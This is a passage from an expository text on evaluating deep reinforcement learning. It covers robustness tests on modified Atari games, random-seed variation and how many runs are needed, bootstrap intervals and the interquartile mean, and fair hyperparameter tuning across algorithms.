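Here $M$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and $o$ and $v$ stand for the original and the variant. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's change is $(5.6-38.6)/38.6=-85\%$, while people gain 55%. On the variant itself, people lose by 12 points and PPO by 15, so their scores are closer than the percentages make them look.

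IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variants that people also played, and the other algorithms lost more. Blüml and colleagues picked those 15 partly because most agents did badly on them, so these counts don't show how often a small change makes an agent fail. Across all 32 variants, PPO's raw score rose on six.

They also tested PPO agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the ordinary image. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt them. In Pong, however, the score of an agent that saw masks of the objects fell only from 18 to 12. So PPO doesn't always learn to depend on the opponent's paddle, although this agent also had a shorter training run.

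### Can an easier game rule out difficulty?

Earlier robustness tests often made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues argue that simplified variants rule out this explanation. If an agent does worse in an easier version of a game, it must have been choosing the right actions in the original for the wrong reasons.

To check that the variants were easier, they recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by the variant, for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on Ms. Pac-Man, whose variant has a different maze and isn't obviously simpler.

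The comparison favours people, because they could keep learning during the variant while the agents' networks no longer changed. The variant also always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. A control group that continued with the original game would have shown how much. Some players may also have known about the change in advance, since the published instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped."

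A bigger problem is that a change can make a game easier for people but harder for a learning algorithm. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo removes a danger, but also the points for punching them. The agent can still earn points from fruit and from reaching the joey at the top of the level, but PPO found no reward even when Delfosse and colleagues trained it on this variant, probably because the change made rewards too sparse. Removing the enemies from Seaquest similarly takes away everything the agent can shoot for points.

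An agent that earned its points by punching monkeys will score 0 when the monkeys are removed, even if it learned the original scoring perfectly. Whether punching monkeys counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Blüml and colleagues judge the agents partly by the game's story, in which a mother kangaroo has to rescue her joey. But the agents were trained to score points, and punching monkeys was a valid way to do that.

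The colour changes are better evidence because they don't alter the rules or the rewards. PPO collapses in Breakout when the paddle and ball turn red, but not when the bricks do, which shows that it depended on how particular objects looked. However, the agents see grey images, so a new colour changes an object's brightness and might make it hard to tell from the background. Training agents on the recoloured game can settle whether this is the problem. In Freeway, the PPO agents of Delfosse and colleagues fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when all the cars were one colour, but agents trained on that version reached 32.7, so the cars were still distinguishable.

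Retraining an algorithm on a variant is a better check on difficulty than human scores, because it measures how hard the variant is for that algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on nine variants, and it reached at least 90% of its original score on seven of them. Added difficulty therefore explains little of the drop in score on those seven.

Freeway also shows why such tests can't yet rank algorithms by robustness. IMPALA scores 35 and PPO 8 when the cars are stopped in one arrangement, but PPO scores 39 and IMPALA 11 when they are stopped at the edge. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the order depends on where the cars are stopped. One possible reason is that the chicken can only move up and down, and an agent that has learned to wait for a nearby car to pass may wait forever if the car never moves.

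Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA copes better overall because of its training method or its network. Their data can't separate these causes, because the agents came from several sources with different training code. The paper also describes PPO's network both as the simple one from DQN and as one in IMPALA's style, so it isn't clear whether it differed much from IMPALA's network.

### Rebuilt and shrunken games

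Memory edits can only change what a game stores in its memory. *ToyBox* (2018) introduced rewriting the games from scratch as an alternative. An experimenter can stop a rewritten game at any point, export its state, edit that state and resume play. This lets experimenters test very specific behaviours, such as whether a Breakout agent aims for the last brick if all the others disappear. The version in *Toybox* (2019) has three games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, and lets experimenters set how random they are.

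The rewritten games look almost the same as the originals and work with the same agents, but they don't reproduce every bug and quirk, so scores on them are not strictly comparable with published Atari scores. Rajan and colleagues cite the Toybox research among work that challenges the popular claim that Breakout agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall to reach the top bricks.

MinAtar, which Young and Tian released in 2019, goes further and shrinks five Atari games to a 10 by 10 grid. Each type of object has its own layer in the input, so the agent has little need to learn to recognise objects. Training takes little compute, but MinAtar changes the images, the size of the world and the pace of the game all at once, so a difference between results on MinAtar and on Atari can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

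In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2021), Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the original Rainbow study on MinAtar and a few classic control tasks. Most of Rainbow's additions also helped DQN in these environments, but predicting a distribution of returns, when added alone, brought little benefit and sometimes made DQN worse. They concluded that small environments can still produce useful scientific insights, at a cost that far more research groups can afford.

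Korkmaz's results suggest that the size of the games may not be the reason. After short training, some distributional algorithms also fell behind on the full Atari games, though this was less clear for C51. Training length could therefore explain part of the apparent difference between small and large environments.

### Delaying the points in Qbert

An experimenter can also use a wrapper, which is code that changes what passes between the game and the agent without changing the game itself. MDP Playground includes a wrapper that delays an Atari game's rewards by a chosen number of steps. The comparison of Monte Carlo and TD on Seaquest lacked this control, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the delay added. Rajan and colleagues tested DQN, Rainbow and A3C, none of which is a finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent, on four other games.

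New agents were trained with delays of up to 8 steps, or about half a second of play. Performance dropped most on Qbert, but across the four games many learning curves with a delay looked just like those without one.

The wrapper may also hide less than the delay in the kit maze did, because it holds back only the reward. In Qbert, for example, cubes still change colour as soon as the player hops on them, so an agent that sees the four latest pictures can tell for a few steps that it has just earned a reward. This makes the wrapper a cleaner but milder test of delay itself.

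Wrappers can have side effects too. Another wrapper in the same library adds randomness to the effects of the agent's actions, and in some games this raised the scores. Rajan and colleagues think the randomness made up for poorly tuned exploration.

### A real joystick and a camera

In all these experiments, the game pauses while the agent chooses its next action. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), the game keeps running at 60 frames per second. The agent watches a small screen through a camera and plays with a robot that moves a real Atari joystick. The whole system costs less than $1,000 to build.

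The robot responds about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, after a signal appears on the screen. This delay is close to human reaction time, but it doesn't include the time the neural network needs to choose an action. The delay varies by move and is less than 130 milliseconds for some moves.

The agent's design suits these conditions. It learns from 12-step returns at 30 steps per second, so its learning targets include rewards from well after a delay of about five steps. It also receives a summary of its recent actions, which helps it keep track of moves that haven't taken effect yet. Javed and colleagues don't report results without these features, so how much they help is unknown.

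The agent learned all six games it tried, in four or five runs of about five and a half hours each. Its results aren't comparable with ordinary Atari scores because Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step over all of training, and the screen signals each reward to the agent only as 1, 0 or −1.

They then tested trained agents on a second robot of the same design, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The paper mentions swapping only the robot and its joystick. If the camera and screen stayed the same, the images can't explain the drop, and small differences in timing are the likely cause. Agents that continued to learn on the second robot improved again on the two games tested, Pong and Kangaroo.

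Physical play adds a delay, a camera image, imprecise movements and a game that doesn't wait, all at once. Javed and colleagues didn't test the delay and the image separately, but their equipment would make this fairly easy. One group of agents could play the ordinary simulated game with every action delayed by ten frames. Another could watch the screen through the camera while the game pauses until each action arrives, which removes the delay. With a third group given both changes and a fourth given neither, an experimenter could measure each effect and any interaction between them. Comparing algorithms would take at least one more agent, since Javed and colleagues used only one.

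## Random seeds, run-to-run variation and the number of runs

Each of the four groups in that Physical Atari experiment would need several agents, because agents trained with identical settings rarely perform equally well. Researchers usually repeat a training run with a different seed, the number a program uses to generate its random numbers. If two algorithms differ by no more than two runs of the same algorithm usually do, the difference may be due to chance.

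### Why identical settings give different agents

Random numbers determine a network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, which stored experiences it trains on and often events in the environment, such as where the next health kit appears. Small differences between runs can grow because the agent collects its own training data. An agent that happens to find a health kit early learns to revisit that part of the maze, so it then trains on different images from an agent that turned the other way.

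Results vary less for a network that learns to classify a fixed set of images than for a reinforcement learning agent, whose actions influence the data it learns from. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers 100 times each. The distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs was at most 5% of the scale. For PPO, it averaged 29% over 21 simulated control tasks.

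Algorithms other than A3C can also produce different runs with the same seed. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies the sources of randomness in training one at a time, because a seed controls only some of them. Graphics processors, for example, can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained DER, a version of Rainbow for short training, 100 times on Atari games and then repeated every run with the same seed. The correlation between the two sets of scores was quite small. A perfectly repeatable run would help find bugs, but a fair comparison depends on how an algorithm performs with other seeds.

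A controlled environment keeps the task the same, but the agent's randomness remains. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds on eight tasks. With 3 seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear for most of training.

Scores also vary for reasons other than the training seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in a single grid-world task, separates the variation due to training seeds, test maps and chance events during testing. The remedies are different: more runs, more maps or more test episodes. Suppose that agents' true average health in the kit maze varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and that single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 30. The average of three runs, each tested on 500 episodes, then has a standard error of

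$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2+30^2/500}{3}}=2.99.$$

Testing each agent on 5,000 episodes would only reduce this to 2.90, whereas training six agents instead of three would reduce it to 2.11.

### Two groups of runs that look like two algorithms

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of seed effects in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test over the whole of training gave $t=-9.09$ and $p=0.0016$.

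There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so at least one split will usually show a striking difference between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference ($p=0.031$), although both sets came from the same DDPG program. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of cases. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the algorithms to have different spreads, had a false alarm rate slightly above 5%. A test based on bootstrap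 intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs, had a rate of about 10%. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

Small samples can also hide real differences. In Henderson and colleagues' results for a simulated walking robot, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 2,285 and DDPG averaged 1,582. ACKTR's lead was 44%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −81% to 112%. Five runs were too few to show either that ACKTR was better or that the two were equally good.

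Choosing which runs to report makes false positives more likely. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select seeds may be making many comparisons without realising it. Someone who trains ten agents and reports the best five has in effect picked the most favourable of 252 possible groups of five.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that both algorithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

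$$\text{gap}=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If $d$ is the gap divided by $\sigma$, solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}\ \text{runs per algorithm}.$$

Detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to success rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per configuration, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. The standard deviation must be calculated across separate training runs, not from the fluctuations in one agent's score during training.

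The formula understates the detectable gap for very small samples because it treats $\sigma$ as known. With three runs per algorithm, it gives a detectable gap of 2.3 standard deviations, but a t-test, which estimates $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs a gap of about 3.1.

Estimating $\sigma$ from a small pilot study is also risky. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison needs 17 runs per algorithm, but a researcher whose five-run pilot underestimated $\sigma$ by 40% would plan only 7. Errors this large are not rare with five runs. The estimate can be even worse with three. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

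*SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers discussed neither repeated runs nor variance. It recommends at least five runs, enough for a t-test to detect a gap of about two standard deviations.

Giving both algorithms the same seeds and comparing their scores in pairs can reduce the number of runs needed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores, the number of runs is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing has no benefit when the correlation is zero. The correlation may often be close to zero in deep reinforcement learning, since Agarwal and colleagues got only weakly correlated scores even when they repeated the same algorithm with the same seeds.

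### When some runs fail completely

These calculations work best when scores follow a normal distribution, but many don't. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 68% of the resulting sets of scores departed significantly from normality. Some of these were lopsided, and some had two peaks.

On pendulum-swingup, a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. If researchers each trained three agents, about a third of them would see no failures ($0.7^3 \approx 34\%$), and PPO would look reliable to them. Two groups of three runs would have different numbers of failures 65% of the time, even though the algorithm is the same.

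This example also shows the difference between uncertainty about an average and the spread between runs:

| Number of runs | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

More runs give a more precise estimate of the average, 0.7, but they don't make the next agent any less likely to fail. A researcher comparing the average performance of algorithms needs the standard error or a confidence interval, while someone who can train only one agent needs the spread across runs. Papers often show the standard error or confidence interval as a shaded band around the learning curve, which readers can easily mistake for the spread.

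The standard deviation can mislead as well. In this example, the range of one standard deviation around the average is 0.24 to 1.16, which excludes all the failures and includes impossible scores. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles and highlighting the learning curves of the runs at those percentiles and the median run. This works well with 100 runs, but with five, the 5th percentile is close to the worst run.

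Some differences are large enough to detect with a handful of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's mean score was 56% of the scale and DQN's was 22%, with standard deviations of 4% and 5%, so the gap was about seven standard deviations. However, Rainbow's results were spread almost as widely as DQN's, so its additions raised the scores without making training much more predictable.

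### Medians and interquartile means on Atari 100K

Most Atari studies combine the scores from many games into a single number, which has its own uncertainty. In 2021, papers on Atari 100K usually reported the median human-normalised score from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what scores a study with only a few runs could have reported. The study took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

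The medians varied so much that some published rankings may have been reversed. For example, the algorithm DER looked better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median requires 50 to 100 runs per game.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose three games have true average scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and only the middle game varies between runs, scoring 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. With one run per game, the median is either 0.1 or 0.4, which averages 0.25 instead of the true 0.2. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

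Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead. It puts the runs from all games in one list, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose that two games with four runs each give these scores:

$$0.1,\;0.2,\;0.2,\;0.3,\;0.4,\;0.5,\;0.9,\;6.0.$$

The interquartile mean is $(0.2+0.3+0.4+0.5)/4=0.35$, while the ordinary mean is 1.075, mostly because of one run. The interquartile mean needs far fewer runs than the median for the same precision. But it also excludes bad runs, so it would still be 0.35 if the lowest score here fell to −5. This makes it a poor choice for measuring how often training fails.

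They also recommended reporting a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. A program resamples each game's runs separately, which is what "stratified" means, so every game keeps its share of the data. It draws as many runs as the game originally had, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the interquartile mean of the combined sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

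With ten runs per game, these bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow. The bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so if none of the three failed, no resampled set contains a failure. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, because there are no other games to add data. This larger number matters for controlled sequences, which usually test one environment at a time.

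Such an interval also does not apply to other games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

They applied the same method to published results after 200 million frames, most of which came from five runs per game. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser overlapped considerably, although researchers considered C51 substantially better. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms perform equally well. On Atari 100K, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was significant with more runs. The algorithms in this study are now old, but its methods have become common. Tanaka and Mahmood count the bootstrap interval of the interquartile mean among the most popular measures of uncertainty.

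### Thirty-seven million runs on small tasks

Small environments allow much more thorough checks of such intervals. In their 2024 paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on fourteen simple tasks, such as grid worlds, chains of ten or fifty states and balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each combination of algorithm and task about 334,000 times, for a total of about 37 million runs, and treated the averages as the true values. They then drew 1,000 smaller data sets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true values.

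When every task had equal weight, the intervals missed the true value too often unless each combination had roughly 50 to 100 runs. Jordan and colleagues also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. The resulting intervals were reliable with little more than ten runs, but they were too wide to distinguish most algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per combination, unless it was clearly ahead on every task.

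This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that ten runs per game were enough for a reliable interval. But Jordan and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be correct at the same time. They also used the ordinary mean, which includes the worst runs, and measured each algorithm's score relative to the others' average scores, which are themselves uncertain.

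Part of the variation they measured also comes from the hyperparameters, because some of their algorithms draw a random step size for each run. Their numbers may therefore be too high for agents with fixed hyperparameters. Still, the study shows that a simple environment doesn't guarantee a clear ranking from a few runs. Such an environment does make many runs practical, since 100 runs of DQN on MDP Playground take only about an hour.

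Jordan and colleagues also surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major conference, excluding mainly theoretical work. Of the remaining 144 papers, 131 (91%) compared the performance of different methods, and 51 (35%) contained experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works. Many did both. Most of the field's experimental evidence therefore comes from performance comparisons, the type of experiment that needs the most runs.

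### The best of 24 evaluations

Amiranashvili and colleagues scored their maze and battle agents as they did their Atari agents, by the best of 24 tests in each of three runs. If test results are independent and normally distributed, the best of 24 exceeds the mean by 1.95 standard deviations on average. Averaging three runs doesn't reduce this bias, because taking the best test inflates the score of every run.

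In practice, the readings from one run are correlated, since a good agent tends to stay good. Suppose each pair of readings has correlation $\rho$. The shared part of the variation raises or lowers all 24 together, so picking the best one gains nothing from it. The expected bias is then

$$1.95\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single reading. With $\rho=0.5$ this is $1.38\sigma$, and with $\rho=0.9$ it is $0.62\sigma$.

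The agents also improve during training, so early test scores are unlikely to be the best. The Q agents explored less and less until step 50 million, and only four of the 24 tests came after that. If only those four can produce the best score, the bias is at most about $1.03\sigma$.

We can put an upper bound on how much of the bias comes from luck in testing. Each test in the mazes covered 500 episodes. Health lies between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation between episodes can't exceed 50, and the standard error of a test can't exceed $50/\sqrt{500}=2.2$ points. The best of 24 tests would gain at most about 4.4 points from luck. With a more realistic standard deviation of 30, the gain would be 2.6 points. Any further gain comes from real changes in the agent between tests, so retesting the best version wouldn't remove it.

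The bias grows with $\sigma$, so it favours the noisier of two algorithms. It distorts a comparison more when only one of them benefits from it, and this has reversed a published ranking. CURL appeared to beat DER, but its reported results were the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its results were far above those reported for CURL. In *TD or Not TD*, every algorithm had the same number of evaluations, so the bias could favour one of them only through differences in noise.

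### Which results of *TD or Not TD* are large enough?

With three runs per agent, a t-test has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 3.1 times the standard deviation between runs. Amiranashvili and colleagues don't list standard deviations with their scores, so the last column of the table shows the largest standard deviation at which three runs would give 80% power.

| Result | Gap | Largest standard deviation |
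|---|---|---|
| One-kit limit: 20-step Q ahead of Q_MC | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| Change in that lead from a one-kit to a two-kit limit | 21.1 | 5.7 |
| 4-kit maze: Q_MC ahead of 20-step A3C | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Battle: Q_MC ahead of 20-step A3C | 13.8 | 4.5 |
| 16-kit maze: 20-step Q with mixed rollouts ahead of constant ones | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Battle: Q_MC ahead of 20-step Q | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 4-kit maze: Q_MC ahead of 20-step Q | 1.0 | 0.3 |

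The second row is an interaction, which involves four averages instead of two. This doubles the variance, so an interaction needs twice as many runs as a simple gap of the same size.

The first result is almost certainly real. All four TD agents beat Q_MC by at least 17.8 points when the episode ended after one kit, and selecting the best of 24 tests is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The gap probably reflects how Q_MC treats the last steps of an episode, but more runs wouldn't show whether it does. The leads over A3C are probably real too, unless scores varied a lot between runs.

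The last two rows show neither a clear winner nor equal performance. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for Q_MC's lead in the 4-kit maze would run from −5.8 to 7.8. Amiranashvili and colleagues conclude that finite-horizon Monte Carlo is not inferior to TD when rewards are sparse. The data fit that conclusion but would also fit a moderate advantage for either method.

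In the experiment on separate perception, Amiranashvili and colleagues describe training one perception system for each combination of target and fixed policy. If several control runs shared the same frozen layers, they aren't independent tests of perception, and there are only five systems to compare, two trained with TD and three with Monte Carlo. Averaged over the two control methods, the TD systems led to 19.0 and 18.3 kills, and the Monte Carlo systems to 33.5, 30.5 and 30.7. The gap between the group means is about 13 kills, while the largest gap within a group is 3, so the result looks solid despite the small number of systems.

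Two other important results, the effects of reward delay and of the 90 sets of textures, are harder to assess because they appear mainly in charts. The 5-step agents lost 30–40% of their score with a delay of only two steps, which is probably too much to be chance. The scores of the individual runs would show how strong the evidence is for Q_MC's lead in the textured maze.

### More levels mean more comparisons

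A controlled sequence tests every algorithm at every level, so the number of comparisons grows quickly. Five agents form ten pairs, which makes 50 comparisons across five reward delays. Even if no agent were better than any other, tests at the 5% level would produce 2.5 significant differences on average, so a researcher who searched the results for an interesting gap would probably find one that was due to chance.

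Colas and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the level becomes 0.001, and the constant in the sample-size formula rises from 15.7 to 34.1. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation would then take 35 runs for each combination of agent and delay instead of 16. The whole delay sequence would take 875 runs, whereas Amiranashvili and colleagues needed 75 for three runs per combination.

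An experiment needs fewer runs if it tests one comparison chosen in advance, such as whether the gap between Q_MC and 20-step Q grows steadily with the delay. That single test uses the runs from every delay level.

Testing at several levels can also strengthen the evidence for an effect too small to detect at any one level. In the sequence that ended episodes after a few kits, 20-step agents beat 5-step agents at all four levels, both for n-step Q and for A3C. The eight gaps range from 1.6 to 8.2 points, and with three runs per agent, few would be convincing alone. But if rollout length made no difference, the 20-step agents would have only a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons. The best-of-24 scoring could contribute to this pattern if the 20-step agents' scores fluctuated more during training. Averaging the last few evaluations instead would show whether it did.

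## Hyperparameters, code and equal treatment

More runs make an average more precise, but they can't correct for one algorithm having better settings than another. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, not including those that describe the network. Testing every combination of three values for each would take 43 million trials for DQN and 847 billion for Rainbow, so researchers search only a tiny fraction of the combinations. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm "partially specified" if its hyperparameters have not been set. Each choice of settings produces a different fully specified algorithm, and experiments can compare only these.

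### Four meanings of "fair"

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a fair protocol as one that gives every algorithm a comparable chance to perform well, which doesn't have to mean identical settings. There are several ways to measure that chance. Suppose algorithms A and B learn a task with a short or a long reward delay, and each can use a low, medium or high learning rate. These are invented scores:

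| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short delay | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| A, long delay | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| B, short delay | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| B, long delay | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The winner, averaged over the two delays, depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting for both algorithms (high) | 52.5 | **55.0** | What happens if I swap the algorithm and change nothing else? |
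| Equal tuning: one random setting per delay | **57.5** | 52.5 | Which should I use if I can afford one attempt? |
| Equal tuning: the better of two random settings per delay | 60.8 | **70.0** | Which should I use if I can afford two attempts? |
| One setting per algorithm for both delays | **62.5** | 55.0 | Which works on different tasks without retuning? |
| Best setting at each delay | 62.5 | **80.0** | How well can each algorithm do at each delay? |

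Using the same settings for every algorithm can favour one of them. A, for example, would win if the shared learning rate were low or medium. The same value can also have different effects in two algorithms, for example if one has much larger training targets. Shared settings are most useful for testing a small change to an existing algorithm, but even then they tend to favour the old version, because researchers chose the settings for it.

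To give algorithms equal tuning effort, researchers must first choose how to measure it. If each algorithm gets the same number of trials, those with more hyperparameters are searched less thoroughly, while equal computing time gives slow algorithms fewer trials. According to the textbook, researchers should report the settings they searched, the number of trials and the measure they used to pick the winning settings.

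Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measure how results change with the tuning budget. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same for every dataset. To evaluate a method, they train 20 agents with settings drawn from these ranges. They then simulate a researcher who takes eight of these agents, tests them one episode at a time and keeps the one that seems best. They repeat this simulation 500 times and plot the average quality of the chosen agent against the number of test episodes. If the curves of two methods cross, the better choice depends on how many test episodes the researcher can run.

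Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each environment. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be its score in environment $e$ with settings $h$, on a scale that makes environments comparable. For $N$ environments, its sensitivity is

$$\Phi=\frac1N\sum_e\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac1N\sum_e\Gamma(e,h).$$

An algorithm's sensitivity is its average score with the best setting for each environment, minus its average score with the best single setting. In the example, A's sensitivity is $62.5-62.5=0$ and B's is $80-55=25$. B scores higher when it can be retuned for each environment (80 against 62.5), but A scores higher when one setting has to be used throughout (62.5 against 55).

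### How retuning reversed an Atari result

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict a game's next screens and then trains on those predictions. It outperformed Rainbow after about 100,000 interactions, or two hours of play.

Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for the comparison. They tried 12 combinations of values for three settings, training five agents for each. But they used only one game, Pong, and trained each agent for 1 million interactions, ten times as long as in the comparison. They ended up with the values that Rainbow already used for long training.

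A few months later, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed the same three settings:

| Setting | Usual Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards in each target | 3 | 20 |
| Interactions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Interactions per update | 4 | 1 |

Rainbow makes about 20,000 updates in 100,000 interactions with the usual settings and about 98,000 with the new ones. The retuned version, now known as DER, matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000 it was roughly 25% ahead, and it did better on 17 of the 26 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not searched exhaustively for the best settings and expected further tuning to help.

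The length of the earlier search probably explains why it missed some of this improvement. Waiting 20,000 interactions before learning uses a fifth of a run of 100,000 interactions but only 2% of a run of 1 million. The search did include earlier starts and an update at every interaction, but no more than three real rewards per target.

The size of Rainbow's lead is less certain, because medians from five runs per game are unreliable. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) tested OTRainbow, another retuned version of Rainbow, and found no clear winner between it and SimPLe. The safer conclusion is that SimPLe's advantage disappeared once Rainbow was tuned for short training.

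Equal effort would also have been hard to define. A full SimPLe run took more than three weeks. On a later study's hardware, a DER run with the same number of environment steps took two to four hours, so more than 100 DER runs could be done in the time of one SimPLe run.

### Do good settings transfer?

Tuning hyperparameters once would be enough if the best settings were the same everywhere. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. On 26 Atari games, they varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN for short training. They trained the agents for either 100,000 interactions or 40 million frames, with five seeds per setting, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

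For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values they had tried and measured how much the ranks changed between conditions. Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2 and 3 on one game and 3, 2 and 1 on another. The first and last each move two places, and the middle one doesn't move. Dividing each change by two, the largest change possible, and averaging gives $(1+0+1)/3=0.67$. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes.

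Good settings mostly transferred between the two agents, where every score was below 0.5, but mostly not between short and long training. When training length changed, the settings that most needed retuning were the number of interactions per update and, more surprisingly, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that is meant only to prevent numerical errors. Transfer was worst between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo could be the opposite of the ranking on Gopher.

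The scores exaggerate how much worse transfer between games is, because they use the difference between a value's best and worst rank, which tends to grow with the number of conditions. With five values ranked at random, the expected score is 0.4 for two conditions, such as two agents, but almost 1 for 26 games. The opposite rankings on individual games are therefore more convincing than the overall score. Ranks also don't show how many points a poor choice loses.

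Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose accepting this drawback and requiring each algorithm to use the same hyperparameter setting in every environment. A researcher first runs every setting a few times in every environment and puts the scores on a common scale. The researcher then takes the setting with the best average score and tests it again with many new runs.

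They tried this with four algorithms on six small control tasks. They ran every hyperparameter setting 250 times and treated the results as its true performance, then drew smaller samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With separate tuning for each task and three runs per setting, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 47% of the time on Acrobot, 54% on Cliff World and 7% on Cartpole. With 30 runs, the rates fell to 22%, 14% and 0%. With one setting for all six tasks, every simulated paper got the overall ranking right, even with only three tuning runs per setting.

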